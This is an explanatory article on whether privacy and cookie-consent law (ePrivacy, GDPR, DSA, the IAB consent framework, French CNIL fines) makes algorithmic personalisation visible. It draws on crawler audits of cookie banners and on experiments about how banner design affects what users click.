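# Can privacy and cookie-consent law make algorithmic personalisation visible?

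## What privacy law asks companies to show

In algorithmic personalisation, software uses data about a person to choose or order what they see, such as the posts at the top of a social feed, the advertisement beside a news article, or the products on a shop's front page. Users see the result but very little of the process. The older rules in privacy law affect that process indirectly, by governing who may collect personal data, on what grounds, and what they must tell the person concerned. Rules about the ordering itself came only in the early 2020s. The European Union has the most extensive rules of both kinds, while California and China have taken different approaches.

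### From a page view to a ranked feed

Suppose Ines opens a newspaper's website on her phone. The publisher's server sends the article along with code from other firms, perhaps one that counts visitors and one that fills advertising space. The code makes her browser contact those firms, which learn her network address, her type of phone and the page she is reading. A firm may also place a cookie, a small file that a website stores in the browser, often to recognise the same person later or on other sites. The cookie may hold only a random number. When Ines later opens a recipe for gluten-free bread on a cookery site that carries the same firm's code, her browser sends the number back, and the firm adds the recipe to a record that already contains the newspaper article.

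Cookies are the best-known way to track people online. *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (Nissenbaum, 2011) described beacons (scripts that capture the state of a browser without the user noticing) and Flash cookies, which survived when people deleted ordinary cookies. Some browsers now block third-party cookies by default, and firms also recognise people by a login or an e-mail address.

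A record of visits becomes a profile once software draws conclusions from it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) calls this profiling and defines it, in Article 4(4), as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate something about a person. According to *Automated Processing*, from the IAPP (an association of privacy professionals), the definition covers predictions about work performance, economic situation, health, interests, reliability and movements. After Ines reads several such recipes and an article about coeliac disease, the firm's software may file her under a dietary or health interest, even though she has told nobody that she has the illness and may not have it.

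The advertising space on her next page then goes to auction. An ad network or exchange, a company that connects advertisers with the publishers of sites and apps, sends prospective buyers a short description of the page and the device, often with an identifier for the person. Each buyer's software looks up the data it holds under that identifier, estimates how likely Ines is to click or buy, and bids. The winner's advertisement appears as the page loads. A baker of gluten-free bread may pay more to reach Ines than to reach the next reader of the same article, who sees an advertisement for a car.

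Ines is logged in to her social network, so the company needs no cookie to recognise her. It records which posts she opens, how long she pauses over a video, and whom she follows. A recommender system, the software that selects and ranks content for a user, gathers several hundred candidate posts and predicts how likely she is to like each one, comment on it or keep watching. In a common design, it multiplies each probability by a weight the company has set, adds up the products for each post, and shows the posts in order of their totals. The system then uses her reactions to make its next predictions. Vicinanza describes platforms' commercial motive as building up users' engagement to sell it to the highest bidder.

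Article 3(s) of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) defines a recommender system broadly, as any fully or partly automated system by which a platform suggests information or determines its "relative order or prominence", including the results of a search that the user started. Under that wording, a feed in date order also comes from a recommender system. Turning profiling off therefore changes what the recommender ranks by but does not turn the recommender off.

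### Four things to make visible

Ines could want to know several different things about all this, and a company can reveal one of them while the rest stay hidden.

| What to make visible | What Ines would learn | An everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | That a company takes data about her | A weather app asks permission to use her location |
| Profile | What the company has recorded or inferred | An ad-settings page lists her as a new parent, though she has no children |
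| Effect | How the data changes what she sees | A shop puts "because you bought a tent" above a row of sleeping bags |
| Alternative | What she would see without it | The same shop shows its general best-sellers to a visitor it does not recognise |

The weather app's request accurately describes what the app collects, but Ines cannot tell from it whether the company also works out her home address and guesses her income from the neighbourhood. The line about the tent gives one cause of the effect and omits any others, such as her age group or the shop's profit margin on sleeping bags. The alternative is the hardest of the four for a user to work out alone, because she can see only her own feed. It is also the one that would let her judge how much the data matters. If the best-sellers and her personal row are nearly identical, her profile has had little effect on what she sees.

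### The laws, 2002 to 2024

The oldest of the European instruments is the European Union's *Directive 2002/58/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2002), usually called the ePrivacy Directive. It originally let companies place cookies if they informed users and offered a way to refuse. Since a 2009 amendment, Article 5(3) has required companies to give users "clear and comprehensive information" and get their consent before storing or reading information on their devices. IAPP's *Changes to the European Union e-Privacy Directive* (2010) reported a stir in online advertising and expected the then 27 member states to apply the change by mid-2011. Consent is not required for storage whose sole purpose is to transmit a communication, or for storage strictly necessary for a service that the user has explicitly requested. The second exception covers a shopping basket but not an advertising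 identifier. Because the article applies when a company stores or reads information on a device, it mainly affects data collection.

The GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, governs the use of personal data. A company needs one of six legal grounds to use such data. If it relies on consent, that consent must be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous". People may also ask for a copy of their data, obtain information about certain automated decisions, and object to profiling.

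California's Consumer Privacy Act, in effect since January 2020, by default lets a business collect personal data and sell it unless the person opts out. The business must provide a conspicuous button for opting out. An amendment that took effect in 2023 extended the opt-out to the sharing of data for targeted advertising. In *Murky Consent*, the American law professor Daniel Solove (2024) counted about a dozen states with similar opt-out privacy laws for consumers in 2023.

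China's provisions on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, apply to the recommender itself. Providers must tell users that they use algorithmic recommendation, publish its basic principles and purposes, and offer either results that do not target personal characteristics or an easy way to switch the recommendations off. Providers must also let users select or delete the tags that describe them.

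The DSA followed in Europe, applying from August 2023 to the largest platforms (those with more than 45 million users in the EU) and from February 2024 to the rest. Platforms must label advertisements and explain on what basis they rank content, and the largest must offer a feed without profiling. *The impact of the Digital Services Act on digital platforms* (European Commission) lists TikTok, Facebook and Instagram among those that let users disable the personalised feed. The companion Digital Markets Act (DMA) instead aims for fair competition in markets with large "gatekeeper" companies, according to *The EU Digital Services Act* (Wolters and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025). Since March 2024 the first gatekeepers have had to obtain consent before combining personal data from one of their main services with data from their other services.

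Over two decades, lawmakers thus shifted their focus from the collection of data towards its effects on users and the alternatives offered to them. One reason is that, under the earlier rules, many users still didn't know why platforms recommended things to them. In the summer of 2020, two years into the GDPR, the Commission held a public consultation on the future DSA and asked whether people could find this out. *Mysterious and Manipulative Black Boxes* (Ruohonen, 2023) counted 583 answers that called the information insufficient and 58 that called it partly or fully sufficient. Respondents to an EU consultation are not a representative sample of the public, and dissatisfied people are more likely to respond. But a ten-to-one margin is hard to explain by that alone, and some respondents had first tried to use their GDPR rights.

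### Notice and choice

Most of these duties rest on the idea that people who know what a company does with their data can protect themselves by accepting or refusing. Americans call this "notice and choice". It goes back to a 1973 report on computerised records by the US Department of Health, Education and Welfare. The report's principles included notice of record systems, a right to correct one's data and a right to prevent new uses without consent, and they helped to shape the OECD's privacy guidelines of 1980. When commercial websites spread in the 1990s, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) applied the same idea to them, and in 1998 it said that users could exercise choice by "simply clicking a box on the computer screen".

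Nissenbaum gives two reasons for its appeal. Many people understand privacy as control over information about oneself, and a choice looks like control. The scheme also suits a free market, where personal data is part of the price of a service. Informed buyers decide whether that price is right, so no regulator needs to judge the bargain.

American and European law apply the idea with different defaults. Most American statutes treat silence as agreement, while the GDPR requires a person to act to give consent. Solove uses "notice and choice" only for the American version. He calls the European one "express consent" and thinks it is much better. Both versions still rely on individuals to understand what they are agreeing to, and both are open to the two classic objections.

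*Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (Solove, 2013) uses "privacy self-management" to mean a system that gives people a set of rights and leaves them to weigh the costs and benefits. Part of the problem is how people decide. Most do not read privacy notices, and those who do often do not understand them. Those who understand them usually lack the expertise to judge the consequences, and the way a company frames the options influences even an expert's judgement. Better education might help with some of this. The article also appeared in Spanish as *La autogestión de la privacidad y el dilema del consentimiento* (2013).

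Daniel Solove argues that privacy notices have structural problems that would defeat even a perfectly rational user. One is that people deal with too many companies to read every notice. In a 2008 study cited by Solove, Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor estimated that an American who read the privacy policy of every site they visited in a year would spend about 201 hours on it. Another is aggregation, the combining of separate pieces of data. Solove imagines someone who gives away 50,000 pieces of data over ten years without harm. They then give away one more, seemingly harmless piece, which a newly written algorithm combines with the old ones to infer something damaging. No notice at any of those 50,001 moments could have warned of this, because the algorithm did not yet exist. Aggregation is the more serious problem for personalisation, since profiling consists of such inferences.

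In the 2024 article, Solove proposes that the law keep consent but treat most privacy consent as "murky", meaning that it gives the company only a weak licence that is always open to challenge. Whatever the user clicked, the company would still have duties of loyalty and of avoiding unreasonable risk. Solove would keep consent because some people are glad to trade their data for a discount, and a regulator who decided for everyone would take that choice away.

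Nissenbaum's objection, the transparency paradox, is that a privacy notice cannot be both complete and readable. Hardly anyone could read a notice that described every data flow, recipient and exception. Cutting it to the length of a nutrition label would mean leaving out who the company's partners are, what they have promised and how they will use the data, and for Nissenbaum "it is the hidden details that carry the significance". Online advertising is the leading example. Nissenbaum guesses that only a handful of experts could piece together a full account of its data flows, that most website owners who hire ad networks are not among them, and that the account would soon be out of date.

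In experiments that Solove reports, Omri Ben-Shahar and Adam Chilton showed people privacy notices of varying simplicity and found that simplicity had essentially no effect on comprehension or on willingness to disclose information. Defenders of notices can point out that patients also consent to operations they only half understand. Nissenbaum answers that patients can rely on the training, licensing and oversight of doctors, while people online have only the consent itself to protect them. She therefore proposes starting from norms about which flows of information suit which setting, and holding websites to those norms. In medicine, for example, a doctor may pass a record to a specialist but may not sell it to a marketer. *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* reports that this theory, contextual integrity, has become perhaps the dominant one among privacy scholars in law and computer science,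 while American state laws have largely stayed with notice and choice.

The paradox applies to written descriptions, and it weakens where a company can show people what it is describing. European data protection authorities say informed consent requires, at a minimum, telling people who controls their data, why it is processed, which types are used, that they can withdraw consent and, where relevant, that their data is used for automated decisions. Ines could read all of that and still not know that a firm had labelled her as having a dietary illness. She would see this immediately on a page showing the label, or by comparing her feed with and without profiling. Neither would show her which other firms hold the label.

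Regulators, journalists and researchers also read privacy notices, more patiently than Ines can, and they can check what a company does against what it promised. In much of its early privacy enforcement, the FTC treated broken promises in these notices as deceptive trade practices, which it could do only because the companies had put those promises in writing.

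## How a cookie banner works and what it reveals

Most Europeans encounter notice and choice through cookie banners. Websites use them to get the consent that the ePrivacy Directive requires, which must now meet the GDPR's stricter standard. The visitor sees a few lines of text and some buttons. Software behind the banner has to block the trackers until she answers, record her answer and send it to every firm it concerns.

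### From page load to advertising partners

When Ines first opens the cookery site, her browser also fetches a script from a consent management platform, a firm that supplies websites with ready-made banners. Common ones are OneTrust, Didomi and Cookiebot. The script checks her browser for a record of an earlier choice, finds none and displays the banner. Until she answers, the script should block the other firms' code from storing or reading anything that needs consent.

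Many of these platforms follow the Transparency and Consent Framework, a standard from IAB Europe, the trade association for online advertising. The framework supplies a common list of purposes for using data, a register of participating firms (the "vendors") and a common format for the user's answer, so one banner can ask on behalf of many firms. *When the Abyss Looks Back* (Singh, Jin and Kim, 2026) reproduces the banner of the German television magazine *Hörzu*, which asked readers to pay €4 or let up to 207 third parties profile them.

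A cookie banner describes personalisation in its list of purposes. IAB Europe's *Transparency & Consent Framework* (2025) separates creating a profile from using it, and advertising from content. Its first six purposes cover everything Ines would recognise as personalisation, and the later ones mostly concern measurement and statistics.

| Purpose in the framework | Legal ground | What it could mean for Ines |
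|---|---|---|
| 1. Store and/or access information on a device | Consent | A firm puts a number in her browser or reads it back |
| 2. Use limited data to select advertising | Consent or legitimate interest | The page is about bread, so she sees an advertisement for flour |
| 3. Create profiles for personalised advertising | Consent | A firm adds the recipe to its record of her interests |
| 4. Use profiles to select personalised advertising | Consent | That record leads a gluten-free bakery to bid for her |
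| 5. Create profiles to personalise content | Consent | The site notes which recipes she opens |
| 6. Use profiles to select personalised content | Consent | The site fills her front page with similar ones |

Legitimate interest is a GDPR ground that lets a company use data without asking, though the person may object afterwards. Vendors could once claim it for profiling too, but IAB Europe removed that option for personalised advertising and content in version 2.2 of the framework, as IAPP reported in *IAB Europe releases Transparency and Consent Framework 2.2*. Vendors can still claim it for purpose 2, according to Didomi's documentation.

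If Ines clicks "accept all", the consent platform stores her answer in her browser as a "TC string", a short line of characters that encodes a yes or no for each purpose and each vendor. Vendors' code on the page reads the string, and the ad request carries it to the exchange and then to the bidders. A bidder that finds a no beside its own name or beside purpose 4 should not use a profile of her. Nothing technical stops a firm from ignoring the string, but other firms in the chain put pressure on it to comply. Google (2026), in *Recent transition to IAB TCF v2.3*, warned publishers that if they missed the deadline for the framework's newest version, it might serve only "limited ads" on their pages or drop the ad request.

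The newest version, 2.3, fixes a gap in what strings told vendors. A vendor that found a zero in the legitimate-interest part of a string could not tell whether the banner had shown its name to the user. According to IAB Europe, such vendors did not know whether they had a legal basis for the framework's "special purposes", such as preventing fraud, to which users cannot object. Some companies had therefore been processing people's data without a reliable way of knowing whether the banner had named them. Every string created since 1 March 2026 must list the vendors that the banner disclosed. IAB Europe says older strings stay valid until users renew or change their choices.

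The last step is to set the cookies or leave them out. Rasaii, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Intractable Cookie Crumbs*, traced this step on the website of the Ritz-Carlton hotels, which uses OneTrust. On a first visit, the page loads a hidden frame from Adobe's audience-management service. A script in the frame creates new cookies and sends them to several tracking firms, along with any cookies the browser already holds from those firms. The firms can then match their separate numbers for the same person and pool their data. If the visitor refuses, OneTrust stores the refusal in its own cookie and the frame does not load on later visits, but the first batch of data was sent before the visitor could click anything.

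### What counts as valid consent

The GDPR's four conditions for consent do not specify where a button should go or what colour it may be. Article 7(3) is a little more concrete, since it requires withdrawing consent to be as easy as giving it. Courts and national authorities have had to work out the rest.

The leading judgment concerns Planet49, a company that ran online prize draws and showed entrants a pre-ticked box for advertising cookies. In October 2019 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that leaving such a box ticked is not consent, because consent requires an action.

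*Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2025) sorts banners into 17 types and matches each with the law or the authorities' guidance. A banner fails if it offers no way to refuse, selects choices in advance or hides refusal behind a settings button. It passes if it has an accept button, a reject button and a way to make detailed choices. A banner with only the two buttons probably fails, because the visitor cannot agree to one purpose and refuse another. The ban on hiding refusal in the settings comes from regulators' guidance, but the EU is considering putting it into legislation. CADE Project's *EU cookie compliance faces pressure as regulators tighten scrutiny and reform stalls* reports that the European Commission has proposed an article on single-click refusal, which was still under negotiation in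 2026.

The hardest case is the "cookie wall", which admits only visitors who accept tracking or, in the paid version, pay instead. Grossman and colleagues class the paid version as probably lawful, because most national authorities allow it at a fair price. Singh and colleagues count it as a dark pattern and think it conflicts with freely given consent. According to *Cookie regulation* (2025) by CNIL, the French data protection authority, a cookie wall is not illegal in itself, but the site must present the alternatives in a balanced way and people must fully understand the consequences of each. The best-known paid version, Meta's, also falls under the DMA.

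The Belgian Data Protection Authority also brought a case over the framework's transparency and governance, and over who is legally responsible for the data involved. According to SmartyAds' *A Legal Stress Test for the TCF*, the Brussels Court of Appeal referred questions to the Court of Justice. In May 2025 the Brussels Market Court ruled against IAB Europe. SmartyAds, which sells advertising technology and so has a stake in the matter, stresses that the resulting legal classification does not automatically extend to everything vendors later do with the data. The framework remained in place, and IAB Europe issued version 2.3 partly to address the criticism.

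Another dispute was about who may complain. The privacy organisation noyb used a standard procedure to file a complaint about the cookie banner of VRT, the Flemish public broadcaster, and the Belgian authority proposed to dismiss it as an abuse of the right to complain. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which settles disagreements between national authorities, found no abuse and told the Belgian authority to examine the banner itself, CADE Project reports. The decision matters for many other banners because organisations such as noyb file complaints in series.

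### The French fines

Many of the best-known cookie fines come from CNIL, partly because it can act alone in cookie cases under Article 82 of the French Data Protection Act. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the authority in the country of a company's European headquarters usually leads the case, which for Google means Ireland. The one-stop shop does not apply to cookies because they fall under the ePrivacy Directive.

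CNIL's early large fines, €100 million for Google and €35 million for Amazon in December 2020, were for cookies set before users consented, as Kaye reported in *French watchdog fines Google 100 mln euros for breaching cookies rules*. A year later, it fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million because google.fr, youtube.com and facebook.com made cookies harder to refuse than to accept, according to Deceptive Design's *Cookies* (2025). It gave both companies three months to comply.

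CNIL fined Google again in September 2025, this time €325 million, for placing advertisements among Gmail users' e-mails and for a cookie breach that affected more than 74 million accounts. CNIL's *Cookies and advertisements inserted between emails* (2025) explains that, until October 2023, people creating a Google account found it harder to refuse cookies for personalised advertising than to accept them. Google then added an equally easy refuse button. CNIL still found the consent invalid, because the sign-up pages did not make clear that people had to accept cookies for either generic or personalised advertisements to use Google's services. Making refusal as easy as acceptance is therefore not enough if people do not know what they are choosing between. CNIL closed its compliance order against Google in September 2026, according to its *Cookies and tracking devices*.

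On the same day in 2025, CNIL fined the clothing retailer Shein €150 million. CNIL's *Cookies placed without consent* (2025) describes a site with about 12 million French visitors a month that set advertising cookies on arrival. When visitors clicked "Refuse all", the site set new cookies and kept reading old ones. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the two decisions made up 98% of the €486 million in fines that CNIL imposed in 2025. Smaller companies received smaller fines for similar conduct. In December 2019, noyb complained about the French *Vanity Fair* website. CNIL ordered its publisher to comply in 2021 and closed the case in 2022, but later inspections found that refusing cookies still did not work. CNIL fined the publisher €750,000 in November 2025.

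The latest fine matters most for personalisation because it concerned a shop's own product recommendations. On 22 October 2026 CNIL fined two companies of the French retailer Fnac Darty a total of €7 million over the Fnac app. About 37,400 people used the app each day (Rijo, 2026, *CNIL fines Fnac €7m after its app tracked users who refused consent*). Without users' consent, the app sent a user identifier and the products viewed to another firm's server. According to CNIL's *Cookies and mobile application*, Fnac used this data to show people products similar or complementary to those they had looked at, and to train the recommendation algorithm.

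According to *La CNIL se penche sur FNAC/Darty* (2026), the French association PURR's account of the hearing, Fnac relied on the exception for services that the user has explicitly requested. Fnac argued that people who install the app want the experience of the shop and are therefore asking for recommendations, and it compared basic personalisation to arranging shelves. It had also left out the consent request to spare users "consent fatigue". The rapporteur, the CNIL member who presents the case, replied that a shop needs no personal data to show phones to someone who searches for a phone, or to suggest a charger with it. Recommendations based on a person's past purchases do need such data.

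CNIL's sanctions committee agreed that consent was necessary. It ordered the companies to show within a month that their new tool obtains consent, or pay €10,000 for each day of delay. During the hearing, its members pointed out that Fnac's turnover had risen even though the company retired the old tool at the end of 2024. This is weak evidence about the value of the recommendations, since turnover depends on much else, but it makes it harder to argue that the app could not function without them.

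### Which of the four things a banner shows

Even a banner that meets every legal condition tells Ines more about some things than others, and it is most useful on data collection. She learns that firms want to store and read information on her phone, and if she opens the vendor list, she can see their names and how many there are. Few other everyday documents would tell her that two hundred companies want this access when she looks up a bread recipe.

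She learns from the banner only that a profile of her may exist. Purposes 3 and 5 mention creating profiles, but the wording is the same for a reader the firms have never seen and for one on whom they hold ten years of data. The label about her diet is not in the banner, and the consent platform that displays the banner would not normally have it. The standard wording makes one short notice fit every vendor by leaving out whatever differs between people, which is one answer to Nissenbaum's transparency paradox.

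The banner reveals even less about the effect of personalisation. It appears before the auction has run and before the site has chosen any recipes for her, so it can only show that personalisation may happen. By the time the advertisement for gluten-free bread appears, the banner has gone. According to PPC Land's *French regulator fines Shein's subsidiary €150 million for cookie violations*, the only explanation on Shein's banner was that cookies served to "offer content tailored to your interests". It didn't mention advertising that followed people across websites, so a visitor could read about a pleasant effect and miss the collection behind it.

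The reject button is the closest a banner comes to offering an alternative, but it does not show what the user would see after refusing. At most the choice is labelled, as when Google offered new account holders personalised or generic advertisements. Ines could try to find out by visiting the page twice, once after accepting and once after clearing her cookies and refusing. But the advertisements change between visits anyway, because different advertisers bid, so she could not tell from a single comparison which differences came from her data.

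### Where banners break down

All this assumes that the banner works, which researchers check with crawlers, programs that visit sites automatically, click the buttons and record which cookies are set. Between January and October 2025, Singh and colleagues sent one to 14,000 sites: 10,000 from a worldwide popularity ranking, 2,000 from the EU and 2,000 with American .us addresses. The crawler compared the cookies present on arrival, after accepting, after refusing and after closing the banner. It detected a banner on 838 of the 1,871 EU sites that loaded, 1,038 of the 8,760 worldwide sites and only 84 of the American sites. The table shows the share of sites with a banner that had each problem. It leaves out the small American group, as US law mostly permits cookies without prior consent.

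| Problem | EU sites (of 838) | Worldwide sites (of 1,038) |
|---|---|---|
| First screen omits the purposes | 428 (51%) | 406 (39%) |
| Refusing takes more clicks than accepting | 518 (62%) | 609 (59%) |
| Site sets cookies before any choice | 375 (45%) | 712 (69%) |
| Site sets cookies after refusal | 196 (23%) | 253 (24%) |
| No way to withdraw consent found | 358 (43%) | 422 (41%) |
| Withdrawal possible but hard | 275 (33%) | 432 (42%) |
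| Visitor must pay to refuse | 72 (9%) | 42 (4%) |

On half of the EU banners, a visitor who reads only the first screen does not learn that profiling is one of the purposes.

The researchers compared the software with 500 sites that one of them had labelled by hand. For the problems they could check by eye, it was right in 92% to 99% of cases, depending on the problem. But the figures need some care because some of the definitions are broad. A cookie that only remembers a refusal needs no consent, yet it could count as a cookie after refusal. The software also classed withdrawal as hard whenever the first screen lacked a sentence about the right to withdraw. The crawl recorded no banner in any region with a visually highlighted accept button, which is hard to believe.

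In December 2024, Grossman and colleagues took screenshots of the landing pages of 2,579 sites, once from an internet address in Paris and once from New York, and judged the banners by hand. Of the relevant sites, 45% had a fully compliant banner. They then used a computer-vision model that estimates which parts of an image draw the eye, and found that 38% of the compliant banners steered attention to the accept button. Looking only for a highlighted button, as earlier researchers had done, would have caught 27%. The rest used subtler means, such as the button's size or position, or a plain link in place of a reject button. Sites based in the EU were about 48% more likely to steer attention this way than sites elsewhere. Grossman and colleagues read this as a response to regulation, in which companies that can no longer hide the reject button make it less noticeable instead. Experiments would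 be needed to measure how far such designs change what people click. Screenshots also don't show whether the reject button works, so 45% is an upper limit on compliance.

*The Privacy Placebo* (Guo and Wei, 2026) proposes an index of the work a visitor must do to reach a real alternative to "accept". It adds up the distance she has to scroll, measured in screen heights, the seconds she has to wait, the number of times the keyboard focus loops, and the number of controls she has to uncover, each with a weight that the auditor chooses. The index includes the effort of scrolling to a reject button below the edge of the screen, which a count of clicks misses.

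Rasaii and colleagues studied a failure that testing a single site cannot detect. Ines accepts the banner on one site, and a tracking firm sets a cookie there containing the number 123. A week later she opens a different site that carries an image from the same firm. Her browser fetches the image and automatically sends the number with the request, before she has responded to the second site's banner. The second site has set no new cookie, but the firm has read the old one and knows she was there. Under Article 5(3), reading a cookie requires consent, just as storing one does.

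To measure this, they ran an automated browser from a server in the EU in July 2024. In each run, the browser accepted every banner it could on the first half of 20,000 popular sites, then visited the second half with the resulting cookies in place. Between 45% and 55% of the sites in the second half sent at least one of these cookies to a tracker before the browser clicked anything there. Refusing cookies had no effect until the browser reloaded the page. The sites then stopped sending about a quarter of these cookies on average and kept sending the rest.

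A browser that has accepted some 3,000 banners carries more cookies than most people's, so the result overstates what a cautious user would experience. The overstatement may be smaller than it seems, because at most 1% of the accepted sites set about 90% of the cookies in question, and accepting on a few of those sites is enough to pick up many of them. Cookie walls on just 90 of the 5,915 accepted sites accounted for over 35% of the cookies. Someone who refuses wherever she can, but accepts on her newspaper's site to avoid paying, still carries its cookies to other sites. The measurement also misses some tracking, because its list of trackers omitted Google's doubleclick.net, whose advertising cookie reached Google in the same way from 2,300 sites.

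Sites with a banner from a consent platform sent 6.9 times as many of these cookies as sites that had built their own. Rasaii and colleagues note that the advertising industry wrote the framework many platforms use, and that such platforms may prioritise high consent rates. A simpler explanation is that sites with dozens of advertising partners are more likely to buy consent software. The 50 most visited sites sent none of these cookies on average, compared with 25 for the top 10,000. This fits with CNIL's focus on fining high-traffic services, but the very largest companies also depend less on other firms' cookies because their users log in.

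Crawls from the GDPR's early years found many of the same faults. According to Singh and colleagues' summary, Nouwens and colleagues (2020) found pre-ticked boxes and obstacles to refusing among 680 banners, and Matte and colleagues (2020) examined about 1,400 and found banners that gave no way to refuse and sites that ignored people's choices. Singh and colleagues' own crawl found no banners with only an accept button, and they credit fines for the disappearance of such banners. The crawl failed to detect highlighted buttons, so it probably missed some accept-only banners too, but CNIL also reports that compliance is improving.

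Withdrawing consent has received less attention than refusing it, and it is often hard to do. Only about a quarter of the EU banners in the 2025 crawl offered a way to withdraw that met the researchers' test of ease. Where a way existed, it was often a footer link or a small corner icon that the banner had not mentioned. Ines accepted months ago and has since begun to wonder about the bread advertisements. That link or icon is her only way back to the list of purposes and firms.

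## What people choose when a banner asks

Crawlers can check whether a refuse button exists and works, but researchers need real visitors to learn what people click and whether a banner's design changes it. Much of the argument over cookie banners is about which figures to believe, because fewer than one person in a thousand agrees to tracking in some studies and nearly everyone does in others.

### The first experiments

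Christine Utz and colleagues (2019), in *(Un)informed Consent*, tested notices on a German website with more than 80,000 visitors. People accepted tracking more often when the notice asked for a simple yes or no than when they had to allow each category or company separately. Utz and colleagues estimated that fewer than 0.1% of visitors would actively agree to third-party cookies if websites followed the GDPR strictly, asking about each purpose and ticking no boxes in advance. The American law firm Fox Rothschild (2019) summarised a web developer's study in which half of users refused cookies when the banner let them, and 90% to 98% accepted when it gave no way to refuse. In both cases, only 2% to 4% opened the privacy notice.

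Nouwens and colleagues used a browser extension to show different consent banners to 40 people. Taking the refuse button off the first screen raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points.

*Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (Graßl, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2021) reports a different result from two online experiments. The first, with 228 participants, used preselected options, visual emphasis and extra clicks to steer people towards accepting. This made little difference, because most people agreed to every request anyway. Oddly, participants felt more in control of their data when refusing took extra clicks. The second experiment, with 255 participants, used the same devices to favour refusal, and preselection and extra clicks did change what people chose.

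All of these studies were narrow in scope, such as one website, 40 people or a few hundred participants answering requests in a study. None followed a large group of people across the sites they normally visit.

### Six banners at random

For *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) recruited American adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and asked them to install a browser extension called Cookie Manager. Of the 1,227 people who started, 563 produced usable data. They were 38 years old on average, about half had a university degree, and each received $7.50 for finishing.

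The extension showed its own banner when a participant first visited a site. If the site also had a banner, the extension replaced it and clicked the option that matched the participant's answer. Many American sites have no banner, so the extension had nothing to click there and a refusal could have no effect. The researchers had told participants that the extension would "try" to pass their choices on. This may have led some to take their answers less seriously, though the researchers excluded the few who admitted to answering with the study in mind.

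Participants first visited 20 assigned sites, large and small, and then browsed as usual for a week. The extension picked one of six designs at random for each person on each site, so the researchers could compare the same person's choices across designs. Their neutral design was a banner that showed "settings", "accept all" and "reject all" together, in that order and with equal emphasis.

With the neutral design, people accepted everything 65% of the time on the assigned sites and 61% of the time in ordinary browsing. The top row of the table gives the shares in ordinary browsing, and the other rows give the changes from those shares in percentage points. Changes of less than two points could be due to chance.

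| Design | Accept all | Refuse all | Close the banner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 61% | 14% | 22% |
| No refuse button on the first screen | +5.4 | −9.4 | +1.9 |
| "Accept" at the top | +3.8 | −0.1 | −4.1 |
| "Accept" at the top, other buttons grey | +3.1 | −1.6 | −2.0 |
| "Refuse" at the top | +0.4 | +2.0 | −2.3 |
| No accept button on the first screen | −42.7 | +8.6 | +30.2 |

Hiding a button changed people's choices a great deal, while button order and colour made little difference. Among the designs that favour the company, hiding the refuse button had by far the largest effect, cutting refusals on the assigned sites by 17.8 points, from 24% to about 6%. That banner also put "accept" at the top, so the figure combines the effects of both changes. *Designing Consent* (Lin, 2026), a later version of the same paper, separates them. In ordinary browsing, hiding the refuse button by itself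 lowered refusals by 9.3 points, mostly because people closed the banner instead. Closings rose by 6.0 points, and the effect on acceptance, 1.7 points, was too small to tell from chance.

The bottom row of the table covers a banner that lets people accept only through the settings. No company would choose this design, but it helps show how strongly people feel. About 70% of those who would otherwise have accepted gave up. On the assigned sites, hiding the option to refuse deterred 74% of those who would otherwise have refused. Going through the settings took about four extra seconds, and roughly seven in ten people did not want to accept or refuse strongly enough to spend that time.

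Closing the banner was the second most common choice in ordinary browsing, and most people misunderstood it. In a survey at the end of the study, 52.2% of participants said that clicking the X meant refusing cookies, 21.7% said it meant accepting them, and the rest were unsure. Most American websites treat a closed banner as permission. Farronato and colleagues report that in Europe, authorities in France and Luxembourg count it as a refusal, while those in Italy and Sweden treat it as no decision. A visitor who closes a banner to refuse cookies may therefore have allowed them on some sites, and nothing on the page shows whether she has.

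On the neutral banner, only about 3% of participants accepted some categories of cookie and not others. Across all designs, 83% of those who made such a choice allowed cookies for preferences and functions, but only 7% allowed cookies for selecting and delivering advertisements. The people who opened the settings were a small and unusual group, but they were the only ones who gave a separate answer about advertising.

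### What the banners cost

Participants took an average of 7.34 seconds to deal with a neutral banner during ordinary browsing. They had visited an average of 53 different sites in the week before the study. If each site showed one banner, they would have spent 53 × 7.34 = 389 seconds, or about six and a half minutes, on banners that week. At the average American wage of $36 an hour, that time is worth about $3.90.

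The sum is probably too high for a typical week. The researchers measured the time from the banner's appearance to the final click, and people may have spent some of that time reading the page behind it. The sum also counts all 53 sites as asking afresh every week, whereas a site normally stores the answer and does not ask again for some time. On the other hand, it leaves out annoyance. In a YouGov poll commissioned by eco, the German internet industry association, 82% said they were tired of the notices and 14% said they were not annoyed (*Four Out of Five Germans Are Annoyed by Cookie Banners*, 2025).

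Farronato and colleagues went on to estimate how much various rules would be worth to users in dollars, including rules they had not tested. This needs a model of how people choose. Each option gets a utility, a number for how attractive it is. Refusing everything counts as 0, and the other options are better or worse than that. The model divides people into three types:

- "acceptors" (45% of users), for whom accepting everything has a utility of 2.66
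- "discerners" (37%), for whom it has a utility of 1.21
- "rejectors" (18%), for whom it has a utility of −4.96

The effort of opening the settings, measured in the same units, ranges from 1.66 for discerners to 2.90 for acceptors. This is why so many people gave up when their preferred button was in the settings. For acceptors and discerners, the effort outweighs the value of accepting.

Because people do not always pick the option with the highest utility, the model turns utilities into probabilities with a standard formula, the logit:

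P(k) = e^u(k) / [e^u(accept) + e^u(refuse) + e^u(settings) + e^u(close)]

The utility of closing the banner depends on what the person thinks closing does. Someone sure that it means refusal expects a utility of 0, and someone sure that it means acceptance expects the utility she would get from accepting. The model then adds a term for the appeal of closing itself, estimated at 0.75 − 1.67/t, where t is the day of the study. The term is −0.92 on the first day, so pressing "refuse" is more attractive than closing. By the third day it is about 0.2, and closing is more attractive than pressing "refuse".

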